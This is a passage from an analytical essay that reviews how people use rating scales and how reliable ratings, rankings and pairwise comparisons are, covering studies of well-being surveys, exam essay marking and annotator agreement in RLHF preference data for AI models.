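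The authors replied that they would not answer point by point because a revised paper was coming. They singled out the question of how few calibration questions could be used. The revision also partly answers the objection about the sample by using around 10,000 people from a nationally representative American panel, but it doesn't cover other countries.

It is less clear how much the correction matters in practice. In the 2023 data, it barely affected estimates of which factors are associated with life satisfaction, which Kaiser considered the most important result and good news for the field. At the 2026 workshop, Ori Heffetz, one of the authors, said that correction could change the price of unemployment, measured in lost income, by a factor of five. But the coefficients in The Unjournal's summary of that day imply that the ratio of the unemployment coefficient to the income coefficient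 falls only from 1.60 to 1.22, so the factor of five presumably comes from a different calculation.

### Whether the steps are evenly spaced

Shift and stretch describe a straight line, so they can't represent a person for whom the step from 9 to 10 is much bigger than the step from 5 to 6. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked British and American respondents to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then to place the eleven numbers along a line, with gaps that matched what they had meant. The sliders for placing the numbers started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer.

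They measured how unequal each person's steps were with an index that is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was 0.174. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods, including one based on height and weight, gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call 0.174 a mild departure from a perfectly even scale, which would score 0. It seems less mild given that, as they note, sliders left in random positions would average about 0.3. But some of the 0.174 is probably error in the task, because imprecise placement can only move a perfectly even scale away from 0.

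To find out how much it matters if the steps between points on a rating scale are uneven, researchers reran the analyses in 73 published papers on well-being, with 28,522 estimates. About 60% of the estimates could change direction under some re-spacing of the scale. Only about 25% could if the new spacing was no more uneven than the respondents' own, and almost none of the papers' statistically significant main results could.

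The same logic applies to the average ratings of two answers. Suppose answer A gets two 4s, and answer B gets a 1 and a 6. A has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if the step from 5 to 6 is worth three ordinary steps, B's 6 counts as an 8 and its average rises to 4.5. The order can reverse because B has both the lowest score and the highest. If A had at least as large a share of ratings as B above every point on the scale, changing the size of the steps could not put B ahead.

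Relative sizes were much less robust. With plausible spacing, the average estimate of how bad unemployment is relative to a given change in income ranged from 2 to 5. An AI developer can therefore put some trust in average ratings to show which of two systems is better, but should be very careful with claims that one system improved twice as much as another.

Benjamin and colleagues report that scale use varies with age, religion and employment, while Kaiser and Lepinteur call the differences largely idiosyncratic, with demographics explaining less than 6% of the variance in their index. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups measured different things. Someone who scores everything two points too high, but spaces their scores evenly, has a large shift but scores 0 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's index.

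Even the percentages are closer than they look. The 7% and 14% are shares of the variance in scale use after the researchers removed measurement error, while the 6% is a share of the variance in a noisy index, and the noise lowers that percentage. Both research teams found that most of the variation is between people with similar backgrounds, so matching annotators by age or education would do little to make their scores comparable.

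### Agreeing, extremes and round numbers

Psychologists call many of these habits response styles. Acquiescence, a tendency to agree or give high ratings whatever the question, resembles a shift. Extreme responding, a preference for the ends of the scale, resembles a large stretch. A third habit, rounding, doesn't fit the straight line. Someone who uses only multiples of ten on a 0–100 slider has an 11-point scale, and will give a 70 to answers that deserve 68 and 72.

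Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) encountered the first two in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*. They played short clips to 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan. A music model had generated the clips from prompts for sweet, sour, bitter and salty music. Listeners rated how well twelve words, including the four tastes and several emotions, described each clip. Each person gave 36 ratings on a 1–5 scale.

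| | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 1 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 2.69 | 26% |
| Argentina | 1.98 | 48% |
| Italy | 1.97 | 47% |

Japanese listeners gave higher ratings and avoided the extremes. To remove such habits, Spanio and colleagues subtracted each listener's average from their ratings and divided by that listener's standard deviation. The overall difference between countries, which had been one of the largest effects in the data, then disappeared. They conclude that much of the apparent cultural difference was a difference in how listeners used the scale.

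That conclusion is too strong, because setting every listener's average to zero also sets every country's average to zero. The procedure would have removed the overall difference even if Japanese listeners had really heard more sweetness, sadness and warmth in the clips. The study has no calibration question that could distinguish the two explanations.

The differences that remained are better evidence of real disagreement. Listeners in Italy and Japan mostly called the rough, dissonant clips sour, while listeners in Argentina called them bitter. A general habit of giving high or extreme ratings can't produce that pattern. The same people also used a slider to show which of two clips they preferred, one from the original music model and one from a version with extra training on tastes. Argentines and Italians slightly preferred the retrained model and Japanese listeners didn't, so there was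 some disagreement about the music itself.

### The remedies compared

Standardising within each rater, as in the music study, needs no extra questions. It is a poor method for happiness surveys because, as Benjamin and colleagues point out, it cannot separate differences in scale use from real differences between people. It works better for ratings of AI answers, because a developer can assign the answers to annotators at random. Then no annotator should have a much better batch than another, and a high average probably reflects leniency.

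The batches have to be large, though, because subtracting an annotator's average in effect compares each answer with the others in the same batch. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for answer quality and 1.5 points for rating noise. With four other answers in the batch, their average is off by about 0.9 points, nearly as much as the 1-point shift that the subtraction is supposed to remove. With fifty others, the error is about 0.25 points.

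Dividing each annotator's scores by their standard deviation adds a risk, because a wide spread can come from carelessness as well as from a habit of using more of the scale. After the division, someone who clicks at random has the same spread as a careful annotator, and so the same influence on the results. Standardising also removes the absolute level of the scores, so the average is zero even if every answer in the project is terrible.

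Anchoring vignettes keep the absolute level of people's ratings. Gary King and colleagues proposed them in 2004 for political and health surveys. Respondents rate a few hypothetical people as well as themselves, and the researcher uses those ratings to translate everyone's answers to a common scale. The method works only if everyone understands each vignette in the same way and each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. The economist Angus Deaton doubted that people understand the vignettes alike, since they may fill gaps in a story with details from their own lives. Prati suspects that the cost of the extra questions is one reason nobody has used vignettes on a large scale in twenty years.

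Calibration questions generalise the idea, but Kaiser's review describes how they tend to involve a trade-off between getting people to agree about what they are rating and getting them to use the scale as they do for their own lives. For example, people are more likely to agree about a grey circle than about a story, but less likely to rate the circle the way they rate their own lives.

In AI feedback, the natural way to calibrate annotators is to have them all score the same reference answer. They can see the whole answer, so they don't have to imagine missing details, and the task is the same as their real one. However, differences in opinion can distort the correction. If the reference answer contains a joke, one annotator may give it a 6 and another a 3 because they disagree about jokes, and a correction would treat that as leniency and harshness. Reference answers with plain factual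 errors or obvious omissions are safer. Using several reference answers also helps, because no single feature then decides the result.

A developer can also change the scale itself. Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, study yes/no ratings on websites, where scores are often so high that they provide little information. They cite a finding that 74% of guest reviews on Airbnb give five stars. They propose asking different users different questions, such as whether an experience was above average or whether it was the best they had ever had.

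The advantage comes from reducing noise. Suppose two users are asked the same question about a fairly poor item, and each has a 30% chance of saying "yes". If one user instead gets an easier question, with a 60% chance of a yes, and the other gets a harder one, with no chance of a yes, the expected number of yeses is still 0.6, but the variance falls from 0.42 to 0.24. Shan and colleagues prove that such a split never makes the ranking worse and nearly always improves it.

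In the ideal case, each user has a different sharp cut-off and the cut-offs are evenly spaced. Four ratings then sort items into five bands, which puts 80% of pairs in the right order and leaves the rest tied. This gives a score of 80%, where the score is the percentage of pairs in the right order minus the percentage in the wrong order. Four ratings with a single question can't score above about 73%. If the website can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, four ratings can distinguish 16 bands and the score rises to 94%.

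These theorems assume that the designer can set the cut-offs. Real users would shift them, so a lenient person might say yes to the hard question and a harsh person might say no to the easy one. The result is more useful for designing questions than for correcting differences between users. A few questions of different difficulty are better than one that nearly everything passes.

### What happens when one person compares

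All these remedies try to estimate the shift and the stretch. When one person compares two answers, there is no need to estimate either. If the person's scores would be shift + stretch × opinion, then the difference between the scores of A and B is

stretch × (opinion of A − opinion of B)

The shift cancels out of the difference. The stretch can change the size of the difference but not which answer is ahead, because it is a positive number. Uneven steps can't change which answer is ahead either, as long as a better answer always gets a higher position on the scale.

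Ratings have the same protection if one person scores both answers and the analyst uses only the order. In the pooling example, that recovers the 68%. Direct comparison raises this to 76% only if comparisons are less noisy, as in Thurstone's model. Ratings also lose more information to rounding. For an annotator with a stretch of 0.4, a true gap of 1 point becomes 0.4 on the scale. Even without noise, the two answers will get the same score about 60% of the time, though the annotator may have no trouble saying which is better.

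A large gap between someone's ratings could reflect a strong preference or a habit of using a wide range of the scale. A simple choice between two options discards both, so it loses real information about how strongly people prefer one option. If three annotators slightly prefer A and two think B is far better, A wins by three votes to two.

Comparisons also don't rank answers to different prompts against each other. Someone who prefers A to B on why the sky is blue, and C to D on how to treat a burn, hasn't shown whether A is better than C. Nor does the preference for C show that it is safe, because one answer wins even when both are bad. To find that out, the developer has to ask for an absolute judgement, such as whether the annotator would be willing to send C to a patient. A lenient annotator will say yes to answers that a harsh one would reject, so absolute questions bring back the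 shift between annotators.

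## Do comparisons beat ratings when their reliability is tested directly?

A comparison removes the effect of an annotator's harshness and may be less noisy than a rating, but it records less information. Researchers have tested this trade-off by having people judge the same kind of material both ways. Comparisons showed their clearest advantage in a study of single words and short phrases, but most of that advantage disappears after accounting for the number of words in each judgement. With exam essays, averaging a few quick ratings has worked at least as well as spending the same amount of time on comparisons.

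### The best and worst of four

In best–worst scaling, a person sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If someone sees A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Those two picks give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all but B and C. An item's score is the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage they picked it as worst, so an item picked as best in 40% of its appearances and worst in 10% scores 0.30.

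Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower judged how positive or negative each term was. For the ratings, 20 workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For best–worst scaling, the researchers put each term into eight different sets of four, and ten workers judged each set. Each method used 64,140 annotations.

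With ten annotations per term in each half, the split-half reliability was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with only three annotations per term, and its advantage was largest when both methods had about five or fewer.

However, a rating covers one term and a best–worst judgement covers four. When both methods reach a reliability of 0.95, workers have read each term 12 times for best–worst scaling and 10 times for ratings. Best–worst scaling therefore saves time only if judging four terms takes less than about 3.3 times as long as rating one. That seems likely for single words, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure times.

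The Spearman–Brown formula roughly estimates how reliable ratings would have been with four times as many of them, which would match the number of readings used for comparisons. The last column below shows these estimates.

| Terms | Number | Ratings | Best–worst scaling | Four times as many ratings (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
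| Phrases with a degree adverb ("very", "fairly") | 724 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Phrases with a modal verb ("might", "should") | 418 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Phrases with a negator ("no", "never") | 444 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Negative phrases with a negator | 326 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

For most kinds of term, the extra readings could explain the whole advantage of best–worst scaling, but not for positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong" and "not hurt". These phrases probably differ little in how positive they are, which lowers reliability under either method, but the reliability of ratings fell far more. This may be because people don't know whether "not hurt" deserves a 0 or a 2, but can easily say it is more positive than "awful" and less positive than "delighted". With only 83 phrases, the exact size of the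 gap is uncertain.

The study also measured test–retest agreement for ratings. When workers rated 180 of the terms a second time, between a few minutes and a few days later, they gave a different number in 37% of cases. The changes averaged 1.27 points and were more common after longer gaps. The study did not run this test for best–worst scaling, so it is unknown whether people would have repeated those judgements more often.

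### History exams

Exam essays are a harder test, because judges have to read several paragraphs before they can compare them. Holmes, Black and Morin (2017) ran this test for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, in *Rank ordering versus marking*. They used three history questions, one from each of three exam boards, with 60 students' answers to each. The questions came from AS-level exams, which students usually take at 17.

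For each question, 12 to 15 examiners judged the answers in two ways. In the ranking task, each examiner put all 60 answers in order, using six or seven sample answers that showed the range of quality. In the comparison task, each examiner saw 60 random pairs online and picked the better answer in each. The conventional marks came from a parallel study, in which six to eight examiners per question used the official mark scheme.

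The researchers measured how closely each examiner's order matched that of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper. For pairwise comparisons, they could calculate only the reliability of the final scores, because no examiner had compared enough pairs to produce an order.

| Exam board | Marking: correlation with principal examiner | Ranking: correlation with principal examiner | Comparisons: reliability of pooled scores |
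| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQA | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| OCR | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Pearson | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

On average, ranking scored 0.59 and marking 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. Examiners agreed with one another about equally under the two methods, at 0.52 for ranking and 0.53 for marking. These figures are correlations between orders, so an examiner's harshness doesn't affect them. The results therefore suggest that ranking has little benefit beyond removing the effect of harshness, at least for essays like these. The test may have been slightly unfair to ranking, since most of the examiners who ranked had never marked that exam paper, and the few who had did somewhat better.

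The 0.88 for comparisons describes scores that pool the work of a dozen or more examiners, and pooling alone could explain why it is so much higher than the other figures. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.53, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.89 for the average of seven examiners' marks.

Holmes and colleagues compared the methods by checking how well each set of scores predicted the students' marks on their other history paper. With all the judgements included, the three methods did about equally well. For the Pearson question, the researchers also tested smaller amounts of data. One examiner's marks correlated with marks on the other paper at 0.47, the average of two examiners' marks at 0.54 and the average of three at 0.57. Comparisons predicted the other marks as well as one examiner did when each answer appeared in about four pairs, and as well as the average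 of two examiners when each appeared in about five.

A comparison took five minutes on average, or two and a half minutes per answer. Comparisons therefore took 10.5 minutes per answer to match one examiner and 12.5 to match two. Ranking took about 15 minutes per answer by the examiners' own estimates, which ranged from 4 to 40 hours for the whole task. Holmes and colleagues assumed that marking took roughly as long as ranking. On that assumption, comparisons match two markers in less than half the time the markers would need.

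But nobody in the study timed the marking, and the advantage over two markers would disappear if an examiner could mark an answer in just over six minutes. The statistical model was also close to failing with only four or five pairs per answer, and Holmes and colleagues say that a real exam would need extra comparisons as a safety margin.

### A quick form of multiple marking?

Comparative judgement builds a scale from many pairwise comparisons. Unlike ordinary marking, it also usually has several people judge each essay, and it combines their choices with a statistical model that removes the effect of differences in the judges' harshness. Marking could use both of these features too. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, argue that they explain why the method works, rather than the act of comparing.

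Benton and Gallacher tested this on 150 English essays of about 500 words from the GCSE, an exam that students in England take at 16. In earlier studies, 16 examiners had compared random pairs of the essays and 17 others had each marked all 150. For each comparison, Benton and Gallacher created a pseudo-comparison from the marks. If an examiner had compared essays 131 and 20, for example, they took one marker's marks for those two essays and recorded the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They settled ties at random. They analysed the real and the pseudo-comparisons in the same way.

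The measure of quality was the correlation between the essay scores and the same students' results on two other assessments, one in English language and one in English literature.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with language assessment | Correlation with literature GCSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's harshness and spread | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
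| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Pseudo-comparisons | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The pseudo-comparisons did as well as the real ones, even though the people who made the real comparisons had marked the paper before and the 17 markers hadn't. Benton and Gallacher conclude that there is "nothing magical" about placing two essays next to each other. But each correlation was based on fewer than 130 students, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, and the study can rule out only a large benefit from comparing.

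Comparisons did have an advantage in speed. A real comparison took 3.5 minutes, while a pseudo-comparison needed two marks, at an estimated seven minutes each, so examiners who compared were about as accurate in a quarter of the time. Marking was still more efficient overall because a mark contains more information than a win or a loss. Two marks per essay took 14 minutes and predicted the other results about as well as 23.5 minutes of comparisons.

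The estimate of marking time is weak because it comes from a questionnaire in which examiners ticked a range of minutes for marking two questions together. Even so, comparisons would match marking only if marking an essay took nearly 12 minutes.

### Quick ratings, rankings and pairs against the clock

If comparisons work well because people can make many of them quickly, quick ratings might work just as well. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested this with 15 GCSE English examiners, using software to record their times. For the quick ratings, examiners scored each essay from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. They also compared pairs of essays and ranked packs of ten.

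Each method had its own 150 essays, so nobody worked faster because they had already read them. The researchers measured how well each method's scores predicted students' marks on a similar essay in another exam. The last column of this table shows how well one ordinary detailed mark predicted those marks for the same essays.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Reliability | Correlation with other essay | Same correlation, one detailed mark |
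| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick ratings | 3 | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 9.2 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 4 | 7.3 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 6 | 11.0 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 10 | 18.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

One detailed mark took 8.9 minutes. In about the same time, three quick ratings predicted the other essay noticeably better than a detailed mark did, while rankings and comparisons predicted it about as well as the detailed mark. Comparisons took roughly twice as long to match the three ratings.

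Examiners took 3.65 minutes to judge a pair of essays, only slightly longer than the 3.13 minutes they took to rate one essay, perhaps because the instructions told them that "gut reaction/instinct is fine". Ranking took 3.06 minutes per essay. But each comparison contributed less than a rating. An essay that appears in ten pairs accounts for five comparisons, since each pair contains two essays, and those five comparisons did about as well as three ratings.

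The reliability column is less trustworthy than the correlations, because Walland and Benton had to calculate reliability differently for ratings than for the other two methods. The differences in prediction between the three methods weren't statistically significant, partly because each method was used on different essays. The result is therefore only modest evidence that ratings are better. It is stronger evidence that comparisons aren't clearly better, since they showed no advantage in a fair test.

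This is consistent with the Mechanical Turk tests by Shah and colleagues, which mostly favoured comparisons. Those tests measured how often people put two items in the wrong order, and a method can lead to fewer of these errors yet still produce less reliable scores per hour.

### What a reliability of 0.9 means

Published studies of comparative judgement often report reliabilities of 0.8 or 0.9. Most of these figures are a statistic called scale separation reliability (SSR). The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score and an estimate of that score's error, and

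SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the scores and MSE is their average squared error. If the variance is 4 and the MSE is 0.4, the SSR is 0.9. The SSR is the same share of variance as in the general reliability formula, but it uses the model's estimate of its errors instead of comparing two sets of judges.

Two meta-analyses have examined how many comparisons it takes to reach a given SSR. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 assessments and found that each item needs to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. At the speed of Walland and Benton's examiners, that is 18 to 26 minutes of work per essay for 0.70 and 47 to 68 minutes for 0.90.

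In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) collected the original data from 101 sets of comparisons, about a quarter of them from outside education. The median SSR was 0.91, and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. The Spearman–Brown adjustment raises the split-half figure to 0.88, which closes most of the gap.

Kinnear and colleagues recommend an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7, and say that ten comparisons per item are generally enough to reach it. They divide the total number of comparisons by the number of items, so each item appears in 20 comparisons. That is more than Verhavert and colleagues' figure for 0.70 and less than their figure for 0.90. When Kinnear and colleagues split the judges into two groups, the correlation between the groups was still 0.7 or less in 3 of the 35 cases with an SSR above 0.8, so reaching 0.8 doesn't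 guarantee that two groups of judges will agree closely.

Researchers disagree about whether SSR can stand in for agreement between judges. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) split each of 26 groups of judges in half and compared the SSR of one half with the correlation between the two halves. The figures were close on average, and they concluded that SSR is a good measure of agreement between groups of judges. They were less sure that it shows how close the scores are to the truth.

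Their analysis also allows for a gap of up to about 0.3 in a single assessment, which they call small. A gap of that size is acceptable for a general statement about comparative judgement, but it matters to someone deciding whether their own data have a reliability of 0.6 or 0.9. Split-half reliability is safer when there are enough judges to calculate it.

SSR is most misleading when a computer picks each pair using the results so far, a method called adaptive comparative judgement. Its supporters say it needs fewer comparisons. Benton and Gallacher's essays were also judged this way, which produced an SSR of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs. But the adaptive scores predicted the students' other results slightly less well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.58, compared with 0.57 and 0.61 for random pairs. If the adaptive scores had really been so much more reliable, they should have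 predicted those results better.

A likely explanation is that early errors affect which pairs the system chooses later. Suppose a mediocre essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. The system then pairs it mostly with strong essays and rarely with the mediocre ones that could correct its score. Errors like this spread the scores further apart, and the formula counts the extra spread as true differences between essays. Kinnear and colleagues found the same pattern across studies and left adaptive data out of their main analyses. An SSR from adaptively chosen pairs shouldn't count as evidence that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

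### Ranking values in a survey

Unlike essay markers, people who state their personal values aren't trying to apply a shared standard. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared ratings and rankings of values in *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (1985). They used the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, which asked which qualities people most want a child to have, such as honesty and obedience.

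The two methods put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole but showed different patterns between individuals. Part of this difference is built into ranking, because moving one quality up pushes another down. With 13 qualities whose ranks vary equally, the average correlation between ranks must be −1/12, whatever people believe. Ratings have no such limit, so people can rate everything highly, either because they consider it all important or because they tend to give high numbers.

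This study shows that two methods can agree about the average while giving different pictures of individuals. That matters for AI feedback if a developer wants to know which annotators value which qualities, not just which answer is most popular. The study didn't test reliability, so it doesn't show which method people would answer more consistently.

### From exam essays to AI answers

In the tests of comparative judgement, judges compare each essay several times, and a score is calculated from those comparisons. In data for training a reward model, an answer may appear in only one pair, so the high reliabilities of comparative judgement don't apply. Even with four comparisons per essay, the reliability in Walland and Benton's study was only 0.38. A reward model can make up for some of this unreliability by learning from many similar answers, but that depends on the whole dataset and the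 model, and none of these tests measured it.

Examiners also have training and a shared idea of a good essay. Kinnear and colleagues' data included three tests in which ordinary people compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. The SSR was below 0.8 in all three, although each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. The reason may be that people like different foods, and extra comparisons don't remove that disagreement. Agreement about AI answers probably falls between agreement about essays and agreement about food, depending on whether people are judging accuracy or style.

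Expertise seems to matter too. In one of the assessments that Verhavert and colleagues studied in 2017, medical professors and laypeople compared the same 22 student reflections on internships. The professors reached an SSR of 0.77 with 19 comparisons per text, while the laypeople reached 0.67 with 30.

The large saving that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found probably doesn't carry over to long answers, unless those answers are as hard to rate as the phrase "nothing wrong". The examiners in Benton and Gallacher's study compared essays at about 300 words a minute, close to normal reading speed. At that rate, reading one 1,500-word answer takes five minutes and reading four takes 20. A best–worst judgement of four long answers would therefore take about four times as long as a rating, but for words, best–worst judgements stopped being worthwhile at 3.3 times.

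Comparisons can be reliable even when the texts are long and similar in quality. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* tested comparisons of essays by learners of English, which averaged about 570 words in one study and 610 in another. Most earlier studies of learners' writing had used texts of 250 words or fewer by writers with a wide range of ability. The researchers expected longer and more similar essays to need more comparisons, because judges get tired and close pairs are harder to decide. They concluded that the method remained reliable, even in the second study, where the essays answered five different questions.

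Benton and Gallacher found no sign that comparisons favoured long essays more than marks did, despite a common worry that people comparing texts will save time by choosing the longer one. With both methods, very short essays did badly, but very long ones did no better than those of average length. But the judges were experienced examiners, and annotators with less training might rely more on length.

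A bigger difference is that examiners usually know the material they are judging, while an annotator may need to look up several claims in an AI answer. An annotator who compares two answers has to check both, instead of only the one they would rate. An annotator working at 300 words a minute has no time to check either answer.

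## How consistently do people judge AI outputs?

In the best-known studies, two people comparing the same pair of AI answers prefer the same one about 60% to 80% of the time. Researchers have rarely asked the same person to judge a pair twice, but the little evidence available suggests that people repeat their choice at a similar rate.

### Agreement between people

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), one of the early projects that made RLHF popular, OpenAI researchers had people choose between summaries of the same text. Paid annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

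OpenAI reported similar figures in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked several answers to each prompt, and OpenAI encouraged them to rank answers of similar quality as ties. The annotators who supplied the training data had passed a screening test and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement.

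For its 2022 assistant data, Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by how often they agreed. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, that is a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.46 for 73% agreement.

How a study counts ties can affect measured agreement more than its choice of annotators. In MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots, judges who were mostly graduate students compared answers from different models. Two judges agreed 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third option, and 81% when ties were left out. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the 63%, along with 66% for AlpacaFarm, another 2023 dataset, as signs of low agreement. But 63% is a better result with three options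 than with two. If people used the three equally, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.45. The 81% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.62, though leaving out ties also removes many of the hardest pairs.

Feng and colleagues also measured how much agreement depends on the answers being judged. They gave part of SAGE, their test for language models that act as judges, to 20 graduate students for comparison. The students judged six answers to each of 50 questions and could declare ties. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, while in the hard version all six came from one strong model. Two different students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders.

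The two students agreed on 85.5% of the easy pairs and 66.8% of the hard ones. The hard pairs are closer to most RLHF data, in which people compare answers from the same model.

Haste probably didn't cause the low agreement on hard pairs. The graduate-level judges in Feng and colleagues' study took an average of 7.3 minutes on an easy pair and 10.4 minutes on a hard one. The examiners in Walland and Benton's study needed only 3.65 minutes to compare two essays.

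Feng and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Each question had 30 judgements across 15 pairs. On average, 2.2 of the 30 judgements would have to change to fit a single ranking for easy questions, and 6.5 for hard ones. They concluded that people struggle to keep their preferences logically consistent.

Most of those changes, however, are needed simply because two students disagreed about the same pair, so at least one of their judgements has to change. Such disagreements account for almost all of the 2.2 changes on easy questions and for 5.0 of the 6.5 on hard ones. The remaining 1.5 aren't evidence that any individual was inconsistent either, because the judgements came from different people. One student may care most about accuracy and another about clarity, and their combined choices can form a circle even if each student is consistent.

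### When the same person judges twice

If two people disagree about which output is better, they may want different things, or they may want the same thing and judge it imprecisely. Developers can find out which by showing each person the same pair of outputs again. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used RLHF datasets seldom include such repeats.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested whether people prefer answers that draw on a chatbot's memory of them. The study recruited 87 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and collected questions they had asked ChatGPT. A model answered each question twice, once with personal information about the user and once without it. The person who had asked the question then said whether one answer was much better or slightly better than the other, or whether the two were about the same.

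Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last column below shows the error rate each result implies under a simple model.

| First judgement | Pairs repeated | Same answer preferred again | Implied error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) | 15% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) | 29% |
| All | 75 | 51 (68.0%) | 20% |

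The model assumes that a person really does prefer one of the two answers but picks the wrong one with probability e, independently each time. The two judgements will match if both are right or both are wrong, so

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If e is 0.2, self-agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

Two different people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time. This is close to the 66.8% agreement on SAGE's hard pairs, so agreement of about two thirds doesn't by itself show that people have different tastes. But the two studies used different people and different answers, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement in SAGE was error.

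The error rate also limits how accurate a reward model can be. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices made by people whose data it was not trained on. The researchers describe this as approaching the self-agreement rate of 73.9%, but a perfect reward model could score higher than that. Self-agreement is reduced by human error in both the original and the repeated judgement, while a perfect model would add no error to the original. With an error rate of 15%, it would match about 85% of people's choices.

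The 20% figure is a rough estimate. It assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, which gives the lowest error rate for a given level of self-agreement. If people were instead certain about 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still repeat 68% of their choices, but their error rate would be 32%.

Ties could move the estimate in the other direction. The study counted a repeat as a match only if the person preferred the same answer again, so a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" was a mismatch. About 18% of the judgements in the main dataset were ties. If the repeats had a similar share, more than half of the 24 mismatches would be ties rather than reversals. Without those ties, self-agreement would be about 83%, and the error rate would be 9%.

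People who change their minds about which output is better haven't necessarily made an error, since they may want a personal answer on Monday and a general one on Thursday. People may also remember their first choice and repeat it, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

The sample is also very small. The margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 points either way even if the 75 comparisons were independent, and it is probably wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

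It is also unclear how well the result applies to ordinary preference data. The researchers used a language model to select pairs with large differences, which should make them easier to judge. But the differences were mostly about the use of personal information, and people may be more ambivalent about that than about whether an answer is correct.

### Scoring similar things twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing collections of ratings. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the models' answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were.

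The researchers used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1, to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called the person inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. For PluriHarms, they set a lower similarity threshold because nobody in that dataset had rated the same prompt twice.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
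| Similarity threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's share of such pairs | 56% | 37% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few bad annotators. That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, the answers differed at least slightly, so different scores may have been right.

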